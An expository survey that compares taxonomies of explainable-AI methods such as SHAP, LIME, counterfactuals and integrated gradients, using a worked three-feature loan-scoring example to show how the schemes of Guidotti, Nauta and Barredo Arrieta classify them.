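# Taxonomies of explainable AI compared

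## What explanation methods do and what a taxonomy of them is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produces the outputs it does. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes an input, such as a borrower's file or a patient's scan, and returns a prediction. Some of these functions are short enough to read, but many of the most accurate ones are not, and researchers call them black boxes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, apply the term to systems whose internal logic is hidden from the user. The logic may be hidden because the owner keeps it secret, as when a bank won't publish its scoring formula, or because the model is too large to understand. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial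 Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, points out that a person can have access to every weight in a deep neural network and still understand almost nothing about it.

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that produces an explanation of a model or one of its outputs. Credit scoring shows why people want such explanations. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three major American credit bureaus. Such a difference can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. Someone denied a loan because of such a score has good reason to ask what determined it and in particular, as Speith notes, whether something in the file served as a proxy for skin colour.

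According to Speith, researchers were publishing several hundred XAI papers a year by 2022. Six papers from 2021 alone offered some form of taxonomy, a scheme that sorts explanation methods into categories along one or more dimensions.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no facts: steady income (I), savings (S) and a past default (D), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is

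2I + S + 2IS − 3D

and the bank approves at 3 or more. The term 2IS makes income and savings worth more together than apart: savings add 1 point for someone without a steady income and 3 points for someone with one. Three facts allow only eight kinds of applicant.

| Steady income | Savings | Past default | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
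| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse |

Our applicant has a steady income, no savings and no default, scores 2, and is refused the loan. The applicant can't see the formula, so to them it is a black box. Readers can see it, and it is short enough for them to check every explanation by hand.

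Start with Shapley values. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on it. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The procedure adds the features one at a time and records how far the output moves at each step. Since the movement can depend on which features are already in, it averages over every possible order. For feature i among d features,

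φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over all groups T of features that leave out i, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. The result is a feature attribution: one number per feature for its share in the output.

A model needs a value for every feature, so researchers give an absent feature a stand-in value, called the reference. Suppose the reference is all zeros, an applicant with no income, no savings and no default, who scores 0. Adding our applicant's income raises the score by 2, whatever order the features are added in. Our applicant's values for savings and default are also 0, so adding them changes nothing. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for income, 0 for savings and 0 for default, which add up to the 2-point difference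 between the applicant and the reference. Order does matter for the one profile that gets a loan, which scores 5. Income adds 2 if it comes before savings and 4 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 3, and savings get the remaining 2.

Savings gets an attribution of 0 because of the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the rule behind this as missingness: a feature whose value equals its reference value gets an attribution of 0. Neither the applicant nor the reference has savings, so the attribution would be 0 whatever the bank's formula. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP instead starts from the model's expected output over the data, so it explains the difference between the average score and this applicant's. If all eight profiles are equally common, the average score is 0.5, and the attributions become 1.25 for income, −1.25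 for savings and 1.5 for the clean record. The lack of savings now counts against the applicant as much as the income counts in favour, though the model and the file are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution means something only relative to assumptions of this kind, and that researchers should report them.

A second explanation comes from a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many variations on one input, runs the complicated model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The simple model is usually linear with few features, and its coefficients serve as attribution scores, as *Algorithms to estimate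 Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes.

A simplified method similar to LIME, without the random sampling or the weights, can be worked by hand. It needs only four points: the applicant and the three profiles that differ from the applicant by one change. The scores are 2 for the applicant, 0 without the income, 5 with savings and −1 with a default. Exactly one linear function fits all four points, 2I + 3S − 3D. Savings, which was worth nothing earlier, now has a coefficient of 3, higher than income's 2.

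The two explanations are consistent. The savings coefficient is what savings would add if the applicant had any. Multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value for that feature (1, 0, 0) gives 2, 0 and 0, which are the Shapley values against the all-zero reference.

The surrogate has a different weakness, which is that its fidelity (how closely it matches the model) can vary between inputs. It matches the bank's formula exactly on the four profiles it was built from, but for an applicant with savings, no income and no default, it gives 3, an approval, where the formula gives 1. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity everywhere.

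The third explanation is a counterfactual, which states a change in the input that would have changed the output. Only three single changes are possible for our applicant. Losing the income drops the score to 0, and acquiring a default drops it to −1. Adding savings (S = 1) raises the score to 5, and the bank approves. The counterfactual is the only one of these explanations that the applicant can act on directly. However, it omits the role of income, even though savings without income would have scored 1 and left the decision unchanged.

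So the three methods, all calculated correctly, give different results for savings. Its Shapley value is zero against the all-zero reference, its coefficient in the surrogate is larger than income's, and it is the only feature that changes in the counterfactual.

### Five other methods

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on the input, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A tree that tests default, then income, then savings reproduces all eight of the bank's decisions, but not the scores.

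Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a reference input to the actual input and adds up how steeply the output changes with each feature along the way. It needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network, but it also works on the loan formula if we treat the formula as a smooth function. With the all-zero reference, it gives the features scores of 2, 0 and 0.

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) also compares an input with a reference. It passes the difference between their outputs backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, using fixed rules to split it among the input features. The features' shares add up to the whole difference.

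TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that a person has chosen, such as dead tissue in a microscope image. It works on the internal activations of a neural network, so it can't be applied to a one-line loan formula, which has none.

Training-data attribution traces a prediction back to the examples the model learned from, for instance by estimating how the output would differ if one of them had been missing from the training data. If the bank had fitted its formula to old loans, this method would explain the refusal with a list of past borrowers.

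### Stage, applicability, scope and data modality

Researchers classify these methods using a few shared terms, one of which is stage. Vilone and Longo's review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates ante-hoc methods, which make a model understandable from the beginning, from post-hoc methods, which explain a trained model from outside without changing it. Many authors call ante-hoc methods "intrinsic". A bank that uses the three-question tree to make lending decisions is using an ante-hoc method, while a bank that runs LIME on a neural network is using a post-hoc one.

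The tree also shows that the label depends on how a model is used. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) excludes trees from its list of post-hoc methods when they make the predictions themselves, but includes them when they imitate a black box. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that a linear model is readable without special design, whereas a concept-bottleneck model, which first predicts human concepts and then derives its final answer from them, is readable only because its designers made it so. Some authors put both in the same category.

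Applicability describes whether a post-hoc method works on any model (model-agnostic) or only on some kinds (model-specific). LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works even on a vendor's product whose internals are hidden. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, and DeepLIFT needs a network's layers. SHAP has versions of both kinds. Exact Shapley values require an evaluation for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice people approximate them. Lundberg and Lee describe two approximations that work on any model and four that are specific to particular types of model. Anyone who lists SHAP as a single entry in a taxonomy has to decide which version they mean.

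Scope separates explanations of one prediction (local) from explanations of the whole model (global). The Shapley values for our applicant are local, and the bank's tree is global. The distinction is not always clear. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanations for models that read microscope slides, adds a middle level for a region or a whole slide. Speith observes that a very large tree may be impossible to understand as a whole even though any single decision is easy to trace. Ribeiro and colleagues give a rough global explanation by choosing a few representative predictions and showing the LIME explanation of each.

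Data modality is the kind of input a model takes, such as tables, images, text, time series or graphs. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that some methods handle one kind and others several. LIME works on several because it redefines what "removing" a feature means for each. In a text it deletes words, and in an image it greys out patches of similar pixels. But Innani and colleagues point out that blanking a patch of a tissue slide produces an image that no longer represents real tissue, and the model's reaction to it can distort the explanation.

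Innani and colleagues treat stage, applicability and scope as independent, so a method's place on one does not determine its place on the others, although they find that most methods in their field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Speith, however, thinks applicability concerns only post-hoc methods. He seems to be right, because if a tree makes the bank's decisions, it makes no sense to ask which other models the tree could explain.

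A more serious problem is that these terms don't describe what an explanation consists of or how that relates to the prediction. The hand-worked Shapley values, the surrogate and the counterfactual are all post-hoc, model-agnostic, local and made for tabular data, so they are classified identically on all four dimensions, yet they give different answers about whether savings mattered. A scheme that distinguishes them has to record the missing information. This is closer to where Cabitza and colleagues (2023) begin, with the explanandum (what is to be explained), the explanans (what does the explaining) and the relation between them.

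### What a taxonomy is for

One modest use of a taxonomy is to orient newcomers, who face several hundred papers a year. Even a crude taxonomy helps them more than reading the papers in order of publication.

Guidotti and colleagues hope that researchers can use their taxonomy to find suitable methods if they know the problem, the type of black box and the kind of explanation they want. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a software toolkit and its own taxonomy, argues that the usual criteria help people understand the literature but don't guide practitioners to a method. For example, a bank that has settled on a post-hoc, model-agnostic, local method for tabular data still doesn't know whether to send a loan applicant a Shapley value or a counterfactual. An applicant who wants to try again next year is better off with the counterfactual, but an auditor who wants to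 know how the bank weighs income would learn very little from it.

Taxonomies can also expose gaps where someone might build something new, as Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) suggest in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) divide the work of building and using a model into six parts, from the data to the channel that delivers the explanation. They find that most methods concentrate on the model's output and neglect the rest. But some gaps may be impossible to fill. If Speith is right about applicability, the cell for ante-hoc, model-agnostic methods will always be empty.

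A taxonomy also helps researchers compare methods. Sarpong and Commey report a result by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean the same ranking of features. Disagreement like this can arise without any error, as it did for the loan model when only the reference changed. Before ranking two methods by quality, a researcher has to know that they measure the same quantity, and a taxonomy that records the reference, as Sarpong and Commey's does, makes that possible to check.

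### What to ask of one

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive categories, so that every object has exactly one category in every dimension. They add that a useful taxonomy is concise, robust (it has enough categories to tell the objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They admit that conciseness and robustness conflict. The four-word vocabulary is concise, but the loan explanations show that this makes it less robust.

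Few taxonomists meet the strict standard, and many don't say whether they are trying to. In *An update for taxonomy designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 160 papers that build taxonomies in information systems research. Only 48% made clear whether their categories were mutually exclusive, and only 37% whether they were exhaustive.

Requiring exclusive categories is probably too strict for explanation methods. LIME fits a surrogate model whose coefficients rank the features, so it belongs in both categories if a scheme lists "surrogate model" and "feature importance" side by side. Speith asks only that researchers look for such overlaps and acknowledge them, and Kundisch and colleagues recommend justifying each exception, dimension by dimension. It seems fair to require that a taxonomy's categories cover the field and that its description state where they overlap.

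Different people should also get the same result when they apply a taxonomy. Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026) tested this in *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*. They built a scheme with four dimensions for what app users want explained, and had two raters independently label 104 reviews. The raters agreed on 75% of the single labels, but on all four labels for only 34% of the reviews. This is close to the 32% expected if agreement on each dimension were independent (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), so each added dimension gives raters another chance to disagree. The exact figures won't carry over to taxonomies of explanation methods, because the scheme sorts users' needs and the researchers picked the reviews deliberately instead of at random. Still, there is little reason to expect methods to be easier to classify, since Speith, who compares how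 eleven papers build their taxonomies, finds that published experts put the same method in different categories.

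## Guidotti and colleagues (2018), who sort by problem, explainer, black box and data

Guidotti and colleagues classify every method by the type of problem it solves, the form of explanation it returns, the type of black box it explains, and the type of data the black box takes as input. They call the form of explanation an "explanator". Examples include decision trees and lists of feature weights.

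The labels form a hierarchy that the survey's structure follows. Each problem has its own section, with a subsection for each explanator, and each subsection groups papers by type of black box. Data type is only noted beside each paper. To find a method for describing a neural network with a decision tree, for example, you would go to the section on explaining whole models, then to the subsection on single trees. There, among the papers on neural networks, you would find Trepan, a 1996 method that runs the network on as many inputs as it needs and builds a tree from the outputs.

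### Four problems

The survey covers two situations. In reverse engineering, a black box already exists and someone has to reconstruct an explanation from its decisions. In design, there is only training data, and the task is to learn a model that people can understand. Reverse engineering splits into three problems, and design is the fourth. In a simplified version of the survey's notation, b is the black box and f is the procedure that solves the problem.

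Model explanation means finding a readable model G that imitates the black box everywhere:

f(b, data) = G

A second function turns G into something a person can read, such as a drawing of a tree or a list of rules. The explanation therefore describes G, and it describes the black box only as far as G imitates it well. An auditor who fits the three-question tree to the results of the bank's formula for scoring applicants has solved this problem.

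Outcome explanation asks for less. The imitator L has to be readable only around one input x, and the explanation e covers only the prediction for x:

f(b, data) = L, and then explain(b, L, x) = e

The linear function fitted around our loan applicant is an L of this kind.

Inspection involves no imitator. The procedure returns a representation v, usually a chart, of how the black box behaves or why it favours certain predictions:

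f(b, data) = v

A typical example is a partial dependence plot, which shows the average output for each value of one feature. Over the eight loan profiles, the average score is −0.5 without savings and 1.5 with them, so the plot for savings would rise by 2 points. It would not show that savings raise the score more when combined with a steady income.

Transparent box design is the problem of learning a readable model c directly:

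learn(data) = c

This formula contains no b. If the bank replaces its scoring formula with a tree trained on old loans, it is solving this problem, even if the tree turns out identical to the auditor's.

Guidotti's team leaves out two complications because it found too little literature on them. One is whether the person seeking an explanation can query the black box freely or has only a fixed set of past decisions. The other is whether that person knows all the features the black box uses. Both matter to our applicant, who can't run the bank's formula on invented profiles and can't know whether the bank also bought data about them from someone else. All the explanations of the refused loan so far assumed free access to the formula and complete knowledge of its inputs.

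### Fidelity and accuracy

An imitator can be good in two different senses. Accuracy compares a model's predictions with what actually happened. Fidelity compares the imitator's predictions with the black box's, and the calculation is the same except that the black box's answers take the place of the truth. In the simplest version, with y as the true outcome,

accuracy of c = share of inputs where c(x) = y

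fidelity of c = share of inputs where c(x) = b(x)

Suppose the bank has one applicant of each of the eight kinds, and only two would repay a loan, the one it approves and our applicant, whom it refuses. The bank's formula is right about seven of the eight. The auditor's tree copies every decision, including the mistake, so its fidelity is 8/8 and its accuracy is 7/8. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income and no past default" has an accuracy of 8/8 and a fidelity of 7/8. It would be a better lending policy than the bank's, but as an explanation of the bank it fails for the applicant who asked, because it implies that our applicant got the loan.

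Fidelity also depends on which inputs are compared. The applicant's linear surrogate matches the black box on the four profiles it was built from but wrongly approves one of the others, so it solves the outcome problem perfectly and the model problem with a slight error.

High fidelity does not show that the imitator reaches its answers in the same way as the black box, because fidelity measures only whether their outputs match. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, object to researchers who present high fidelity as if it did. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can build another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated explanations. The auditor's tree is a harmless case of the same thing, since it matches every decision without adding up a score.

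### Explanators, black boxes and data

Guidotti and colleagues list eight explanators. Decision trees and decision rules are models that people can read directly. Feature importance gives each feature a weight, and a saliency mask highlights the parts of an image or text that mattered. Sensitivity analysis measures how the output varies as the inputs vary, and partial dependence plots chart the relationship between output and inputs for a few features at a time. Prototype selection returns a typical or similar example along with the prediction. Neuron activation shows which neurons respond to a given input.

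The list of black boxes is shorter: neural networks, deep neural networks, tree ensembles (many decision trees whose predictions are combined) and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. A fifth label, "agnostic", covers methods that work on any of them.

Of the 54 methods in the survey's summary table, 22 address model explanation, 13 inspection, 12 transparent design and only 7 outcome explanation. Forty handle only tables. In 2018 Guidotti and colleagues knew of no work on interpretability for data other than images, text and tables, although they mention that people also feed sequences, networks and movement data into models. Methods for such data soon appeared, including GNNExplainer (2019), which explains neural networks that work on graphs.

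The loan explanations fit the scheme as follows. The data are tabular throughout.

| Loan explanation | Problem | Explanator | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to the bank's decisions | model explanation | decision tree | agnostic |
| The same tree making the decisions | transparent design | decision tree | none |
| Linear surrogate near the applicant | outcome explanation | feature importance | agnostic |
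| Integrated Gradients | inspection | sensitivity analysis | deep neural network |
| Shapley values | outcome explanation | feature importance | agnostic |
| Counterfactual | outcome explanation | none of the eight | agnostic |

The row for Integrated Gradients is odd because the survey puts the method under a different problem from LIME, although both give one number per feature for a single prediction. The survey's definitions don't consistently support this split. LIME builds a local imitator and Integrated Gradients doesn't, but neither does Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image using a network's internal activations and which the survey files with LIME under outcome explanation.

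The survey doesn't include SHAP, so the row for Shapley values is based on the survey's definitions. The closest method it includes is a 2010 one by Kononenko and colleagues, which also draws on cooperative game theory. The survey describes this method as agnostic and aimed at individual predictions of black boxes, but lists it under transparent design, the one problem without a black box, which looks like a clear mistake.

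Counterfactual explanations fit this taxonomy worst. They don't require a model that imitates the black box, and none of the eight explanators is a change that would have reversed the decision. The closest method in the survey, by Tolomei and colleagues (2017), follows the paths through a forest of decision trees to recommend changes that would turn a negative prediction into a positive one. The survey lists it under model explanation, as a form of feature importance, where a rejected applicant seeking advice on what to change would probably not look.

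### Where the nesting breaks down

The scheme includes stage, applicability and scope, but not as separate dimensions. The problem type determines stage, since transparent design is ante-hoc and the other three problems are post-hoc. Applicability is an extra entry in the list of black boxes. The problem type determines scope only for model explanation, which is always global, and outcome explanation, which is always local. Inspection and transparent design can be either, so anyone who wants all the local methods has to search three of the four sections and read the descriptions.

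The black-box label can also mislead, because it records the type of model a method was made for, and the method may work on other types too. Trepan uses only the network's answers to queries, so it would work just as well on a support vector machine, but the survey lists it under neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues address this with a yes-or-no column, "general", for methods that only query the model. Older work on rule extraction calls these methods pedagogical and those that use the model's internal structure decompositional.

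The survey sometimes mixes up its levels. The second level should be the explanator, but both model explanation and outcome explanation have a subsection called "Agnostic Explanator", a label that describes the black boxes. LIME is in one of these subsections rather than in one on feature importance. An appendix partly fixes this with separate flat lists by problem, explanator and black box. These lists are arguably a more useful index, because a reader can start from whichever of the three they know.

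The summary table lists each method under exactly one problem, even where the text gives it two. REFNE extracts rules from a group of neural networks, which is model explanation, but according to the survey it can also learn rules directly, which is transparent design. A method by Baehrens and colleagues shows which features most influenced a particular decision. The text describes it as an inspection for outcome explanation, but the table lists it only under inspection. A strict hierarchy forces this choice because a paper can't easily go in two chapters, whereas independent labels would allow both.

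The scheme also does not classify methods by the explainee, the person who receives the explanation. Guidotti's team does discuss that person's expertise and available time. Someone handling a disaster has less time than someone processing a loan, and so needs a simpler explanation. But the team made neither a label, perhaps because there was little to record. Few of the works they reviewed considered expertise, and none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

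Emamirad, Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, compare existing surveys, including Guidotti et al.'s, and criticise the field for neglecting users. They find that nearly all the surveys classify by properties of the method and only two cover what end users know and need. The criticism seems fair, although their own classification is shaky in places. It treats "local" and "model-specific" as the same thing, but LIME is local and works on any model.

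### Starting from the data

Three of the 2018 authors, including Guidotti, later reorganized the scheme with Bodria and others. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) puts data type, previously a minor part of the scheme, at the top level. The second level is the kind of explanation a method returns. Tables have feature importance and rules. Images have saliency maps and concept attribution, where TCAV naturally belongs. Text has highlighted words and attention scores, which indicate how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Prototypes and counterfactuals are available for all three. The version published in 2023 adds a separate section on time series and graphs.

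The new order suits someone with a practical task. A bank employee, for example, knows that the data are in a table long before they know whether they have an "inspection problem". The counterfactual now has a category too. Each method also now has separate codes for stage, scope and applicability, so a reader can pick out the local methods without reading every description.

Sorting by data type first also has a drawback, because it separates explanations that are nearly the same. Feature importance, saliency maps and highlighted words all give a score to each part of the input, whether that part is a column, a pixel or a word, and LIME can produce all three. A reader who looks only at the chapter on images may not realise that the method described there is also used on loan files.

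Separate codes don't guarantee consistent coding either. In 2018 the team classified Trepan and DecText, a similar tree-building method, as general, meaning they work on any black box. In 2021 Bodria and colleagues classified both as model-specific, although the methods, which date from 1996 and 2002, had not changed in between. Presumably the 2021 classification is based on what the methods were built for, and the 2018 one on what they can do. Both readings are reasonable, but a taxonomy has to state which one it uses.

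### 312 papers on six dimensions

Nauta and colleagues kept the four problems but dropped the hierarchy. They mainly studied how researchers test explanation methods, and found that a third of the papers introducing a method offered only a few illustrative examples as evidence that it worked. They classified a large number of papers to find this, so their work also provides a rough census of the field.

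They searched the proceedings of twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing a form of "explain", "explanation" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and the like left 494. Of those, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learning model, and 312 of the 361 introduced a new one.

The authors chose search terms to keep out irrelevant papers and accepted that they would miss relevant ones. The search missed some major papers, including those on DeepLIFT (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) and Integrated Gradients (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). Both appeared in 2017 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the twelve, but neither title contains any of the search terms. The counts therefore probably understate the share of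 attribution methods, whose authors often write "attribution" where others write "explanation".

The reviewers coded each paper on six dimensions: the input data, the type of explanation, the problem, the model, the model's task, and how the explanation is produced. The last dimension separates post-hoc methods, models with built-in interpretability, and a small third group of models that learn to explain from example explanations written in advance. A paper can have several values on one dimension, so REFNE's two roles would no longer be a problem.

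They also tightened one of the four definitions, so that inspection now means explaining some property of the model globally. Integrated Gradients therefore belongs under outcome explanation, next to LIME, because it explains single predictions.

For the type of explanation, they looked only at the format of the output, not how a method produces it. That gave 14 categories, some of them very similar. A list of scores is feature importance, scores laid out in two dimensions are a heatmap, and a plain yes or no for each part of the input is "localization". They separated these because different formats call for different tests. Counterfactuals have no category of their own because, in this team's view, they answer a different kind of question but still take one of the 14 formats. Bodria and colleagues had just given them their own category. Each decision follows from what the team wanted to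 sort by. Our applicant's "add savings" would be a counterfactual in Bodria and colleagues' scheme, but would be classified by its format in this one.

Nauta and colleagues checked the reliability of their coding only for the decision whether a paper belonged in the review. Two people judged 81 of the papers independently and agreed on 68. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.625 out of a maximum of 1. That is respectable, especially as the first reviewer had found most of the 81 difficult. There is no such figure for the six dimensions, where the decisions are harder and more numerous, so small differences between categories shouldn't be given much weight.

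The large differences are probably real. Among the 312 papers, 64% explain single outcomes, 30% do inspection, and few build a readable imitator of a whole model. In the 2018 survey's table, by contrast, 22 of 54 methods imitate whole models and only 7 explain single outcomes. The contrast is partly due to the changed definition of inspection and to the samples, since the earlier list goes back to 1994 and includes many old methods for turning networks into trees and rules. Even so, a shift this large suggests that researchers' interests moved from whole models to single predictions. Nauta and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People may care more about particular decisions, global methods may be harder to develop, and nothing guarantees that an imitator works the way the original does.

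Feature importance is the most common type of explanation, at 27%, followed by heatmaps and localization, which are variants of it. Images, text and tables are still the most common inputs, and 63% of the papers deal with classification. The papers are distributed most unevenly by type of model. Three quarters explain neural networks, which form a single category here whether deep or not, and 15% present methods described as working on any model. The black-box label therefore barely distinguishes between papers in most of the field, and a scheme that uses it has to divide neural networks further.

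## Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020), who divide explanations by model family

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) subdivide neural networks by architecture, which Nauta and colleagues do not. Their review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, sorts about 400 papers into a tree whose lower branches are families of models. The publications portal of Tecnalia, the research centre where three of the authors work, lists 9,856 citations for the review.

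### The tree, level by level

The taxonomy first divides by stage, into transparent models and post-hoc explanation. Six families count as transparent: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours (which gives a new case the majority label of the most similar past cases), rule-based learners, generalized additive models (which add up one curve per feature) and Bayesian models (which use probabilities to represent how variables depend on each other). The paper's summary table marks post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for all six.

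Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide only post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones, which fits Speith's view of applicability. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) counts transparent models as model-specific by definition, because reading regression coefficients only works on a regression. That is also coherent, but the label doesn't help anyone choose between transparent models because it applies to all of them.

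The model-specific side then splits into shallow models, meaning anything not built from layers of artificial neurons, and deep ones. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list types of explanation under each family, and they recognise six types in total. Lipton (2016) had already described four of them in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. The other two are simplification, which builds a simpler model to imitate the original, and feature relevance, which scores the inputs.

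| Branch | Types of explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | simplification (sometimes local), feature relevance, visualisation | LIME, SHAP |
| Tree ensembles | simplification, feature relevance | one tree trained on the ensemble's answers |
| Support vector machines | simplification, local, visualisation, by example | rules built from the training points nearest the boundary |
| Multilayer networks | simplification, feature relevance, text, local, visualisation | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients |
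| Convolutional networks (mostly for images) | feature relevance, visualisation, text, local | Grad-CAM |
| Recurrent networks (for sequences) | feature relevance, local | relevance scores passed back through the network |

Simplification becomes less common as networks get deeper. Several methods turn a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) into rules or trees, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found very few that handle deeper ones. One of these, DeepRED, builds trees that can be large and slow to construct. Researchers turned to feature relevance instead. For support vector machines, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found no explanation method published after 2017. They suggest that deep learning had drawn researchers away, or that people already understood these models well enough.

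Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say they checked whether each method could work on any model, regardless of its paper's title, but the results are uneven. They list influence functions, a form of training-data attribution, as model-agnostic, although the method needs gradients and so can't run on an ordinary decision tree. They also put it under feature relevance, although it returns training examples. Conversely, they list the statistician Leo Breiman's test for random forests under tree ensembles, but it could be used with any model. The test shuffles one variable's values among held-out cases and measures how much accuracy drops.

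Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also place counterfactuals under feature relevance, so our applicant's counterfactual, "add savings", is in the same category as the Shapley values that assigned zero to savings. They acknowledge that LIME belongs to both simplification and local explanation. Speith criticises the overlap between the local, visual and feature-relevance categories.

### Three grades of transparency

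The review takes three grades of transparency from Lipton and nests them:

simulatable ⊂ decomposable ⊂ algorithmically transparent

A model is simulatable if a person can think through all of it. It is decomposable if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation separately, without extra tools. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can understand how it gets from input to output, even if that takes mathematical analysis.

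The bank's formula gets the highest grade because it has only three readable inputs and one interaction, so a person can work out our applicant's score in seconds. If the bank collects 30 facts instead of three and adds a term for every pair, the formula has 30 + 435 = 465 terms. Each term still has a plain meaning, but nobody can keep them all in mind, so the model is only decomposable. If the bank then replaces the facts with statistical blends of a customer's transactions, the terms lose their plain meaning, and the model is only algorithmically transparent.

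Lipton's own definitions don't nest, so a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. If the bank's three facts were renamed A, B and C, anyone could still calculate the score, but nobody could say what the terms mean. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this by requiring readable inputs for simulatability. Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably reaches a unique solution, and a procedure that nobody understands could still produce a very short formula. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues redefine this grade in terms of the path from input to output, but then illustrate it with a linear model's error surface, which concerns training.

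The bigger trouble is that the tree assigns transparency to whole families. The bank's formula can be rewritten without changing any of the eight scores:

score = 2·max(0, I) + max(0, S) − 3·max(0, D) + 2·max(0, I + S − 1)

The last term adds 2 points only for someone with both income and savings, as 2IS did. This version is a multilayer neural network with four hidden neurons, one for each "max". In the summary table, multilayer networks meet none of the three grades and need post-hoc analysis, while the 465-term regression needs none. Lipton had warned that a deep decision tree or a huge regression can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that a single neuron is simulatable, but they make no exception for small networks in their table.

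The grades are still in use. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compare sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and give each method a primary grade. They grade polynomial regression (which fits weights to features and their products) as decomposable and symbolic regression (which searches for a mathematical expression that fits the data) as simulatable. Either method could return the bank's exact formula, which would then get a different grade depending on which method the bank used. The grade really belongs to the fitted model, though grading the method is fine as shorthand for what it usually produces.

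Whether a model needs explaining also depends on the reader. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience and concede that even logistic regression may need post-hoc explanation for lay people. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% when given natural frequencies (counts, such as 3 people in 100). Their tree does not account for the audience. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, partly for interpretability. The tree classes such models as transparent and needing no explanation method, even when the reader is a borrower who was refused because of the score.

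### A separate taxonomy for deep learning

Near the end of their review, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues offer another taxonomy for deep learning alone. It extends the one in *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), which classifies explanations by the part of a network they are about.

Explanations of processing show why a particular input led to a particular output. Gilpin and colleagues compare them to a program's execution trace, which records what the program did on one run. Such explanations include LIME's linear approximations, decision trees, extracted rules and saliency maps.

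Explanations of representation describe what information the network contains, much like describing a program's data structures. Researchers study the role of a layer, a single neuron, or, as in TCAV, a direction across many neurons. This approach is appealing partly because there are fewer things to study. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, performs about ten billion operations on one picture but has only about a hundred layers.

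Explanation-producing networks are designed to be easier to explain. Some use attention, which weights parts of the input and so shows what information passes through. Others learn disentangled representations, in which each dimension stands for one meaningful factor, and others generate a sentence giving a reason for the decision.

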